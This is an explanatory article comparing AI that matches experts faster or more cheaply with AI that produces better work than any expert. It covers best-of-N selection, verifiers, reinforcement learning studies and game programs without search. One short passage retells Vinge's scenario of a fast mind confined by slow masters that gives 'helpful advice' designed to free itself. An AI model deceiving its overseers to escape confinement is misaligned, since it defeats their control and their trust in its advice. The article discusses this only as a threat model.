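# Faster and cheaper than experts, or better than any expert: two kinds of superhuman AI

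## In what ways can a machine outdo human experts?

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms people at one or more tasks. It may do what experts already do, but faster, more cheaply or in more subjects than one person could learn, or it may produce work better than anything a person could make. Writers on the future of AI have made this distinction since at least 1993, under several names. It matters for how much AI could speed up science and what could go wrong in the process.

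Suppose a panel of judges scores plans for making new molecules, and the best chemist who ever lived scores 100 for a plan that takes her a hundred days. System A never scores above 98, but it finishes a plan in one day for a dollar. System B needs a year and a million dollars for each plan. Nine in ten of its plans are worse than the chemist's, but one in ten scores 120.

Both systems are superhuman, but in different ways. A drug company that has a hundred molecules to make and doesn't need a score above 95 would pick A, which is superhumanly fast and cheap. In the hundred days the chemist spends on one plan, A supplies all hundred for a hundred dollars. But if a molecule needs a plan scoring 110, none of A's plans will work, however many the company orders. The company needs B, which is superhuman in quality but does poorly on speed and cost.

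*Quality* is how good a single piece of work is, regardless of the time, money and attempts it took. The *ceiling* of a person, group or system is the quality of the best work they can produce with stated resources. People tend to leave out the resources, but B's ceiling is 120 only for a buyer who can pay for many attempts. Ten attempts cost ten million dollars, and since each has a 90% chance of falling short, there is about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that all ten will. A buyer who can afford only one attempt would do better to hire the chemist.

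A machine has a *speed advantage* if it produces work of a given quality in less time than people need, and a *cost advantage* if it produces that work for less money, and so in greater quantity. The two usually occur together, but running many cheap copies of a machine produces more work without always producing it sooner. *Superintelligence 5*, part of a 2014 series of online reading notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would.

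*Breadth* is the number of fields in which one system works at expert level. If System A could also draft contracts and read X-rays as well as a specialist, it would be broader than any chemist, but its chemistry would still stop at 98. A system can also far outperform people at some tasks and still be narrow. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that gives equal weight to ten cognitive abilities, so that breadth counts. By that test, the systems of the time were narrower overall than a well-educated person but far ahead of one on some tasks.

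Quality is much harder to measure than speed or cost because it has no units. A's hundredfold speed advantage is a ratio of two times measured in days. B's score of 120 is not "twenty per cent better" than the chemist's 100 in the same sense, because the size of the gap depends on how the judges built their scale. *Superintelligence 5* makes a similar point about minds, that it is not obvious what multiplying qualitative intelligence by some factor would involve.

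### Better than which people?

"Better than humans" leaves out half of the comparison. Here are some more invented scores to set beside the chemist's.

| People in the comparison | Their best score | System A (at most 98) | System B (at best 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical working chemist | 60 | better | better |
| Recognised expert | 85 | better | better |
| Best individual ever | 100 | worse | better |
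| Best research group, given ten years | 130 | worse | worse |

A is superhuman in quality compared with working chemists, but not compared with the best one. B outperforms any individual, though a well-run research programme still does better. A claim of superhuman ability is incomplete without its *human reference*, the people with whom the machine is being compared.

Percentile scales help only partly. Morris and colleagues proposed one that has become popular. In the version given by *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms all humans. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives the same thresholds as shares of people but drops the word "skilled". That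 makes the thresholds much easier to reach, since almost any working chemist is better at chemistry than 99% of people. The first paper ranks AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, as virtuoso, while the second ranks it as superhuman. Percentiles of individuals also don't measure how a system compares with groups.

Definitions of superintelligence differ on whether to compare a machine with individuals or with groups. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He excluded companies and the scientific community, although they can do things that no individual can. He argued that they are not intellects and that they do badly at much that a single person can do easily, such as holding a conversation in real time. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in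 *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, set the threshold for AGI at the median individual and the threshold for superintelligence at large groups of experts.

Genewein and colleagues also point out that people can do more with better tools and textbooks, so a machine that beats the experts of one decade might not beat those of the next. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. A comparison with human experts therefore also needs to specify a date and the tools the experts may use.

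A comparison between machines and people may also need to specify a price. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, the opening note in the 2014 series, observes that a "human-level" machine could be one that matches people at any price or one that matches them at the price of a human, a difference that matters to employers. It also raises the question of whether machines would count as human-level if they replaced nearly all workers because they were so cheap, while often doing a worse job. Such machines would fall short of human level in quality but be well past it in cost.

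### From two kinds of superhumanity to three

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the two kinds in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He was arguing against Eric Drexler, who believed that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of their own time, prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He called this fast-thinking form "weak superhumanity" and guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a millionfold speedup, two weeks outside are about 38,000 years for the mind.

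"Strong superhumanity" would require more than running a human-equivalent mind faster. Vinge could not say precisely what it would be like, and he used the analogy of a dog's mind run at high speed. He said most speculation about superintelligence seemed to assume the weak kind, but he thought the strong kind was a better guide to the world that would follow.

Weak superhumanity is only a speed advantage. Strong superhumanity roughly corresponds to a higher ceiling on ability, but not all of its features require one. Vinge lists its essential features as communication at widely varying bandwidths and selves that can copy, merge, grow and shrink to suit a problem, yet a program of merely human ability could also copy itself. An older definition that Vinge quotes, from I. J. Good in 1965, does not separate the two kinds. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" far surpasses the intellectual activities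 of "any man however clever", which compares it with the best individual human but doesn't specify whether it is superior in speed or in quality.

Bostrom (2003), in a set of questions and answers on transhumanism, adopted the distinction between the two kinds, calling them weak and strong superintelligence. He described the strong kind as both faster and qualitatively smarter than a human brain. He doubted that the boundary was sharp, because a person who had enough time and scrap paper and never made an error could in principle compute anything a computer can.

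The 2014 book expanded the two kinds to three. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes the book's example of a mind sped up a millionfold, which could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* uses the book's definition of a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. According to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

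Speed superintelligence is a speed advantage. Quality superintelligence is a higher ceiling, but it also requires a minimum speed. System B would fail that requirement because it spends a year on a plan that takes the chemist a hundred days, even though its best plan is better than hers. *Superintelligence 5* describes the quality form more loosely, as the ability to carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot in practice, without necessarily being better or faster at the tasks humans can do. System B comes much closer to meeting that description.

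The collective form is hard to classify. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes, and that a collective looks more like a means to such improvements than a further kind of improvement. A thousand copies of System A can certainly do more work, but they may not be able to divide it well enough for the result to score above 98. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually give rise to the others.

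The three forms don't include breadth because Bostrom had already made it part of the definition of "superintelligence", a word he reserved for intellects that greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. Other writers combine breadth with the other advantages in a single definition. In the table of AI types in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the outperformance can be in "generality, quality, speed, and/or other measures". A and B could both meet such a loose definition, so a reader would learn very little about either from it.

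### What better hardware supplies

Some of these advantages come to computers almost for free. An AI is a program, and Genewein and colleagues build their account on that fact: its developers have its complete description in code, and any sufficiently powerful computer can run it. When a faster chip comes out, the same program runs faster, and nobody has to understand how it works or redesign it. Nobody can move a chemist's mind to a quicker brain. They list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power:

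- input and output speed (current language models can take in several books in seconds)
- internal processing speed
- the size of working memory, and the capacity to memorise
- substrate independence, meaning that a system can move from one computer to another, perhaps even while running
- lossless replication, which covers the program and its accumulated memories and lets operators back up, pause and restart copies at will
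- high-bandwidth sharing of experience, in which copies pool records of what they have done, or even the raw signal from which they learn

Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year, as it has for six decades. Over ten years, that growth alone would make a fixed program roughly 58 times cheaper to run, even without advances in AI research. When they include more efficient algorithms, which do require research, they estimate that running costs fall by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a workload that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They add that the savings could be smaller because more advanced systems may need much more computing.

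On that schedule, one of System B's million-dollar plans would cost about $244 after six years, but the system's best score would still be 120. A buyer with a million dollars could then afford about four thousand plans instead of one, and at least one of them would almost certainly score 120. Falling costs therefore improve what a fixed budget can buy, but only up to the best score the system ever produces. System A would still score no higher than 98, even at a small fraction of a cent per plan.

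Most items on the list do not improve the quality of the work. Faster input, faster processing, a change of computer and more copies all deliver the same work sooner or in greater quantity. Genewein and colleagues note that running more instances of a system does not make the individual model more intelligent, though large organisations of them might be much more capable collectively. Extra processing speed can improve quality if the system uses it to reason for longer, but the gain depends on how much the task benefits from more thought.

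Better memory seems more likely than speed to improve quality directly. A chemist cannot hold every published reaction in mind while she chooses the next step. A system that could might find a plan that she would miss however fast she worked. But Genewein and colleagues cite N. Lawrence's counterargument that people take in and give out information so slowly that they have to form deep internal models and abstractions, and that a machine without this limit may never learn to form them. Training on human writing seems to give models some grasp of human abstractions, but it is unclear whether this is enough.

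Shared experience can also raise quality, because learning changes what each copy can do. A chemist learns mostly from her own failed reactions and the few that colleagues publish, while a thousand copies of one system could each learn from the failures of all the others. However, Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of someone else's actions can be insufficient for learning to make one's own decisions.

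The list doesn't include a better method of thinking because it was meant to collect properties that scale with computing power. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with the later book, Bostrom (2009) counted faster processing and easy copying among the advantages of machines. He distinguished these from "qualitative" advantages, namely superior architectures and learning algorithms, which he thought were harder to predict and possibly more important. *Superintelligence 5* mentions a more concrete possibility from the book: engineers might give a machine powerful dedicated software, comparable to the human visual system, for subjects that people have to work through by slow general reasoning. An improvement of that sort would raise the limit on how well a machine can think, and someone would have to invent it, because faster chips alone would not provide it.

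When someone announces that an AI has beaten the experts, readers therefore need to know which experts it beat, and whether it produced better work or work of the same quality sooner, for less money or in more fields. The difference matters because a System A in every laboratory would bring forward chemistry that people were going to do anyway. A single System B might supply plans that no individual chemist would have found, and chemists might struggle to check those plans before trying them.

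## Can speed or numbers make up for lower quality?

By definition, the invented System A cannot write a plan that scores above 98. Real systems have no ceiling set by definition, and a developer whose AI is fast, cheap and mediocre may hope to get better work from it by running it for longer or running many copies. This works for some tasks and fails for others, depending mostly on whether someone can pick out a good answer from among many bad ones. If it always worked, a quality advantage would just be a very large speed or cost advantage, and there would be only one way for a machine to be superhuman.

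### The argument that "better" only means "faster"

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on a paper tape. He modelled it on a clerk working with pencil and paper, and argued that it could carry out any calculation that has definite steps. A person can follow the same rules, so, as Bostrom remarked, someone with enough time and scrap paper could compute anything a computer can, including the output of an AI. On this argument, a computer's only advantage over a person is speed.

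A computer can do a language model's arithmetic far sooner than a person could. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a study of repeated attempts by language models, estimates that a model needs at least two arithmetic operations per token for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A small model with eight billion parameters therefore needs at least 16 billion operations per token. At one operation a second, a person would spend about 500 years on each token and more than 50,000 years on a reply of a hundred words. A person who got one step in twenty wrong could remove most of the errors by repeating each step several times and keeping the most common result.

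The problem with the argument is that the clerk contributes only labour. If he worked through System B's program for long enough, he would write down a plan that scores 120 without knowing any chemistry, but without the program he wouldn't know where to begin. People can carry out any procedure they are given, but doing better chemistry requires finding a good procedure.

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, makes a stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), one about understanding as well as calculation. He argues that people are "universal explainers" who can come to understand anything that can be explained, including any idea a machine might have. In his view, another intelligence could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with computers.

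Even if Deutsch is right, "better" and "faster" still differ for anyone with a deadline. He allows people as much time and memory as they need, but a ceiling depends on the resources available. If mathematicians would need ten thousand years to find a proof, it is above their ceiling for this century, and a machine that finds it next week has done something they could not.

### What a faster mind still lacks

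Vinge's analogy of a speeded-up dog's mind supports the opposite view. He asked whether a thousand years of dog life would "add up to any human insight". Those years would presumably produce an enormous number of dog thoughts. He added that a dog's mind might do better if someone "cleverly rewired" it first, so he thought the dog needed a better-organised mind.

Deutsch could accept all of this about dogs. In his view, people can create explanations and dogs can't, and there is no second threshold above that one. Vinge's analogy will therefore persuade only readers who already suspect that a mind could surpass ours as ours surpasses a dog's. Nobody has a decisive argument either way, because the only minds available for study are below the supposed second threshold.

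Memory and lifespan limit what a fast mind can do. Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity*, a revised version of his essay, that a mind of fixed capacity would after a few thousand years look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". With a millionfold speedup, it would reach that state in a day or two. Written notes extend a memory, but they don't let the reader hold more of a problem in mind at once. That limit matters unless the problem can be broken into small pieces.

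A simpler limit on speed is that some problems have too many possible answers to try them all. A lock with twenty dials of ten digits each has 10²⁰ combinations. A thief who tries one per second may need about three trillion years to open it. If he works a million times faster, he may still need three million years. A second thief notices that each dial clicks faintly when it reaches the right digit. She sets the dials one at a time and opens the lock in at most 200 tries, which take a little over three minutes at one per second.

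If the locksmith adds another dial, the thief's search takes ten times longer, but his rival's takes only ten more seconds. Even if the thief worked a million times faster, six extra dials would cancel out the speedup. Computer scientists call this kind of multiplying growth *exponential*. A better method can avoid the multiplication altogether, whereas speed only divides the total time by a fixed number.

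This argument also has limits. Some problems have no known shortcut, and a cleverer mind would have to search for the answer like everyone else. Where a shortcut does exist, a less clever mind working a million times faster might eventually find it too.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom's 2014 book offers a compromise based on that last possibility. As *Superintelligence 5* summarises it, fast minds, large collectives and qualitatively better minds are each especially good at different tasks, so they differ in *direct reach*. But each could eventually create the others and, through them, do their tasks too, so their *indirect reach* may be the same. For example, a million fast copies of an ordinary chemist might never write a plan that scores 120 themselves, but they might spend a few subjective centuries on AI research, invent System B and have it write the plan.

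The compromise assumes that the starting mind is capable of the research and that the research will finish before anyone needs the answer. A dog's mind would not be capable of it, however fast it ran. The research may also depend on experiments that run no faster for a fast mind than for a slow one. Two systems can therefore have equal indirect reach and still differ greatly in what they can do this year.

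Numbers usually make up for lower quality less well than speed does. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a group has to split its task into parts that members can do at the same time, spends effort on communication, and cannot finish any single part sooner than one member can. A single mind with the same total capacity avoids these problems, so it should do at least as well. A group may still have an advantage when its members know different things and try different approaches, though one fast system could try those approaches one after another.

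### Fifty thousand players against one

A 1999 chess game tested numbers against a single exceptional player. Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, played White over the internet against a World Team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team voted on its moves, and each side moved at most once every two days. Three years earlier Anatoly Karpov, another world champion, had easily beaten a crowd that voted the same way. Microsoft, which hosted the new match, therefore recruited four strong teenage players to recommend moves to the voters and opened a forum for discussion.

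The crowd did much better this time. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, found a tenth move that nobody had tried in a recorded game, and the team played it. The game became so difficult that Kasparov later said he had never put as much effort into any other. Krush kept a tree of continuations and updated it with the suggestions and refutations that people posted on the forum. Much stronger players began to send her their ideas. Her recommendation won every vote from the tenth move to the fiftieth.

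Specialised computer databases later proved that the position with seven pieces left on the board was a draw if both sides played perfectly. On move 54, three of the four advisers suggested moves that would have kept the draw. The voters chose the move suggested by the fourth, Krush, which gave Kasparov a forced win. The World Team resigned after four months and 62 moves.

The team had found good enough moves but failed to choose one of them. The game is a useful example of what large numbers of players can contribute, but it was only one game and a poor comparison between a crowd and a single player. The World Team had help from grandmasters and chess programs, while Kasparov sometimes consulted two colleagues and read the team's forum during the game. Many of the 50,000 voters probably did little more than vote for someone else's idea. The crowd seems to have done better than Karpov's opponents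 because a small group collected ideas and tested them against one another.

### How selection turns quantity into quality

A crowd or one fast machine can do better than its average attempt by making many attempts and keeping the best. Engineers call this *best-of-N*, where N is the number of attempts. The *verifier* is whatever is used to tell which attempt is good, such as a proof checker, a test suite, an experiment or a human judge.

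Suppose a cheap program writes plans for making molecules, and their scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Its average plan is as good as a typical working chemist's. On the invented scale from earlier, a recognised expert scores 85, the best individual ever scores 100 and the best research group scores 130. If the attempts are independent and the judge is perfect, the best of 100 plans scores about 85 on average (2.5 standard deviations above the mean), which matches the expert. The best of 10,000 scores about 99 (3.9 above), just below the best individual. The best of a million scores about 109 (4.9 above), which beats the best individual but not the best research group.

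Each further hundredfold increase in attempts raises the best score by less than the one before. To match the research group's 130, the program would need a plan seven standard deviations above its mean, and it would write about 780 billion plans for each one that good. The bell curve is unreliable that far from the mean. Real scores might stop at some level, as System A's do at 98, or very good plans might be more common than the curve implies.

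Variety also matters, because when someone can pick the best of many plans, a program with a lower average but a wider spread can produce a better winner. A second program might average 70 with a standard deviation of only 5, which makes it the better choice for a buyer who wants one plan. But the best of 100 of its plans would score about 83, against 85 for the first program, and the best of 10,000 would score about 89, against 99.

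These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but attempts by one program usually resemble one another. If it has misunderstood the molecule, all its plans will share the mistake, and the judge can't correct for this by choosing among them. The judge also makes errors, and the plan with the highest marks tends to be one that the judge has overrated. Let *m* be the gain in standard deviations for independent attempts and a perfect judge, *ρ* the correlation between attempts at the same problem, and *s* the typical size of the judge's random errors divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If everything follows a bell curve, the average gain is then

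gain = *m* × (1 − *ρ*) / √(1 − *ρ* + *s*²)

The table applies the formula to the first program. In the column with one fault, either the attempts have a correlation of 0.5 or the judge's errors are as large as the spread of the scores (*s* = 1). These two faults happen to have the same effect. The last column combines them.

| Attempts | Independent attempts, perfect judge | One fault | Both faults |
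|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | 78 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 87 | 76 |
| 1,000,000 | 109 | 94 | 80 |

If the judge is imperfect and the attempts are correlated, a million attempts don't reach the expert's level. If correlation is the only fault, a million attempts are about as good as 2,000 independent ones. A company in this position would gain more from a better judge, or from a program that tries more varied approaches, than from lower prices.

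### When an attempt either passes or fails

Many tasks are pass or fail, such as proving a theorem or guessing a password. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. When *p* is 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 459 give a 99% chance. When *p* is 0.01%, a 99% chance takes about 46,000 attempts, which may still be affordable if each one costs a fraction of a cent. When *p* is zero, more attempts don't help, but it can take a great many attempts to distinguish a very small *p* from zero.

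That calculation shows only whether the attempts include a right answer. Finding it can be harder. Suppose a program is right 1% of the time, and a verifier accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts all 100 right answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the 595 accepted answers are right. Making ten times as many attempts would multiply both the right and wrong accepted answers by ten, leaving that share unchanged.

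A verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones is fairly reliable on easy problems. If half of all attempts are right, about 95% of the answers it accepts will be right. If only one attempt in a thousand is right, that share falls to about 2%. The verifier's reliability therefore depends on how its rate of false acceptance compares with the program's success rate, which is low on hard problems, where repeated attempts would be most useful.

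Checking again can help if the verifier's mistakes are random. A second independent check of the same kind would raise the share of right answers from 17% to about 80%. But a test suite that overlooks a certain kind of bug will overlook it every time, so running it again doesn't help.

### Experiments with repeated attempts

Brown and colleagues gave language models of 2024 up to 10,000 independent attempts at problems in mathematics and programming. They recorded *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. Coverage rose with the number of attempts in nearly every case, often smoothly. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming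 problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia was trained on too little code.

Many cheap attempts sometimes beat one expensive one. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in software projects, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with up to 250, when the best system of the time fixed 43% with one. The projects' own tests decided which fixes counted. Even five attempts per fault paid off, as this comparison of models working with the same software tools shows:

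| Model | Attempts per fault | Faults fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

Within a family of models, the curves of coverage against attempts had similar shapes, and a stronger model's curve was mostly shifted towards fewer attempts. On a given task, the smaller model therefore needs roughly a fixed multiple of the larger model's attempts to match its coverage. This holds only while the smaller model has some chance of success, as Pythia's zeros show.

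Without an automatic checker, most of the gain disappeared. On the mathematics problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to choose a final answer from the attempts, either by taking the most common one or by using a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Over the same range, the biggest improvement in success rate from either method was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote can't pick out a right answer that appears only rarely. The reward model, however, could have drawn on signs of correctness in the text. When the researchers read 105 of the model's solutions to easier word problems that had reached the right answer, the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them, which a better verifier could have used.

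Automatic checkers make mistakes too. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the short test suites of two programming benchmarks to decide which programs to accept, then ran the accepted programs through far longer, hidden test suites. In one task, a program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One accepted program turned decimals into whole numbers, and the short suite missed the error because it contained no decimals.

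Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the tests but were wrong. As a result, some couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they tried. If GPT-4o's first attempt is right more often than the weaker model's passing answers are, further attempts by the weaker model can't close the gap, because the answers that pass will still be wrong at the same rate. Stroebl and colleagues also found that the wrongly accepted programs were harder to read, with worse naming and formatting.

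Further attempts can even make things worse. The researchers gave a model one point for a correct program and deducted points for each faulty one that passed the tests. With a four-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. The first few attempts solve the easy tasks, leaving mainly hard ones, for which an answer that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. The effect was much weaker for some families of models, and the experiments covered only short programming tasks with tests written by people.

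A proof checker, by contrast, never accepts an invalid proof. It may reject some valid proofs or fail to finish checking them, but then the AI system only has to make more attempts. Open mathematical problems therefore suit AI systems with large budgets, provided somebody has translated the problems correctly into the checker's language.

### Does training on verified attempts widen what a model can solve?

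In the 2024 experiments, models made extra attempts after a user had posed a problem. Developers also use repeated attempts during training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, an automatic verifier marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This could let the model solve problems that it could never solve before, or it could mainly reduce the number of attempts needed, so that the model succeeds at once where it used to succeed one time in a hundred.

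*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind rare correct answers to grade-school problems and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the original model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They concluded that training had made the models quicker to find solutions already within their range but had narrowed that range, much like the program above with the higher average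 and smaller spread. Training models to copy a stronger model's reasoning did add new solutions.

Later work has repeated the result and disputed what it means. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports the same pattern in two smaller models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) asks why training would so often fail to improve success over many attempts if it taught new reasoning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests an explanation. Some problems that the model couldn't solve in 256 attempts do become solvable, but as training continues, the model loses the ability to solve more and more of the problems it could solve before. Training only on problems where all eight practice attempts had failed let the model solve more problems within 256 attempts than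 the original model could. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can join steps a model already knows into chains of reasoning it never produced before. By contrast, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that successful training often requires the original model to have a reasonable chance of producing good answers. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the question unresolved and suggests that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. That seems the fairest reading for now. Yue and colleagues tested small models and the methods of early 2025, and they expected that more training and better exploration might change the result.

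### When do cheap attempts raise the ceiling?

A verifier can lift a system past the best human only if it can recognise good work that no human has produced. A proof checker can do this because it applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. The rules of a board game determine who has won, even when a program plays better than any person, and an experiment shows whether a reaction works even if no chemist understands why. Human judges can sometimes do it too, because people often recognise a right answer that they couldn't have found. But judging a new theory or a twenty-year strategy may take as much skill as writing one, and in such cases generating more candidates also gives the judge more chances to be fooled.

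Verification can also be expensive. If a laboratory test costs $10,000 and takes a month, the chemist's employer can't afford to test a million plans, even if the program writes them for free. It has to discard nearly all of them using a cheaper, less reliable method, which brings back the problem of the noisy judge. Cheaper computing will make little difference here unless it also makes the tests cheaper or the first screening more accurate.

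Checking the work in parts can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a synthesis has ten steps, and a program has a one-in-ten chance of getting each one right. It will get all ten right only about once in ten billion attempts. If a chemist can test each step before the program moves on to the next, the program needs about ten attempts per step, or a hundred in all. Like the clicks in the lock, the tests show when each part is right, so a mediocre program can produce a plan that would otherwise have required a much better chemist or extreme luck.

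Repeated attempts help only if every step has some chance of success and the attempts vary enough. Suppose the program always gets nine steps right but always fails at the tenth, because that step needs a reaction nobody has thought of. Even at a thousandth of the price, the program still couldn't make the molecule. Someone would have to build a program or find a chemist capable of thinking of the reaction.

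## What do games show when the machine's speed is limited?

Speed is easier to separate from quality in games than in chemistry, because the rules determine who wins and the organisers can limit how long each side thinks. Players usually measure strength by Elo rating, which is calculated from game results. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of their games, and one rated 400 points above should win about 91%.

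A program can examine tens of thousands of positions each second, so with the same time limit it can consider far more positions than a person. Researchers have therefore tried stricter limits. In board games, they have switched off the program's ability to look ahead or cut its thinking time to a fraction of its opponent's. In video games, they have limited how often the program can act and how quickly it can react.

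### How strong is a program that can't look ahead?

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind published in 2017, combines a neural network with a search. For a given board position, the network assigns each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The search explores lines of play from that position, using the network to choose which moves to try and to evaluate the resulting positions. The program then plays the move that the search explored most.

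In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested the network without the search, so that it played the move with the highest probability. The other programs in the tournament had five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network and search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
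| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion, Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | 3,055 |

The program's Elo rating fell by 2,130 points when its search was removed. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win more than a third of its games against AlphaGo Fan but only about 2% against AlphaGo Lee. The network seems to play like a professional, but the program needs its search to beat every human. The zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, so the ratings don't mean that the network kept 59% of the program's strength.

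This comparison puts the network at a disadvantage, because professionals look ahead and the network does not. People would play worse than usual if they had to choose every move at a glance, so the network may well be better than any person under that restriction. Silver and colleagues did not test people this way.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play chess without looking ahead to the opponent's replies (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first circulated as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*). They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, estimated the winning chances after every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these 15 billion estimates. During a game it scores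 each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score. Memorising positions would not be enough, because almost every game soon reaches a position the network has never seen.

The network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in blitz, chess in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Against other programs on the same site, it was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable because they seldom play each other, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

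The network also had some help from Stockfish, which does search, so its 2895 rating is not quite a result for chess without search. The network has no memory of its earlier moves, so in an easily won position it could switch between different ways of winning and never finish. To prevent this, when its top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, Stockfish checked them and chose one.

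Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament that included AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Both played with and without a small search. *CHSM8* (2026) gives similar figures for a newer model, ChessLFM. The table shows how much weaker the programs play without search. For AlphaZero and Leela, it uses the stronger of each program's two searchless versions.

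| Program | Without search | With search | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |
| ChessLFM | 1,687 | 2,001 | 314 |

The ratings are mainly useful for comparisons within a row, because opponents and search times differ between rows. Chess also has many draws, which compress its Elo scale. Even so, a gap of 440 points means that Leela without search would score only about 7% against Leela with it. ChessLFM gained 314 points by taking about 30 times as long per move, or roughly 60 points for each doubling of that time.

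*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a later Leela network as grandmaster-level without search, although the only human opponent in the paper's test was a player rated a little over 2100, who lost all five games. So far, programs without search have reached the level of very strong human players, and all the programs that no person can beat use search.

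### Less time to think

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues kept its search but reduced its thinking time. They first gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, lost 6 and drew 839. In shogi it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion.

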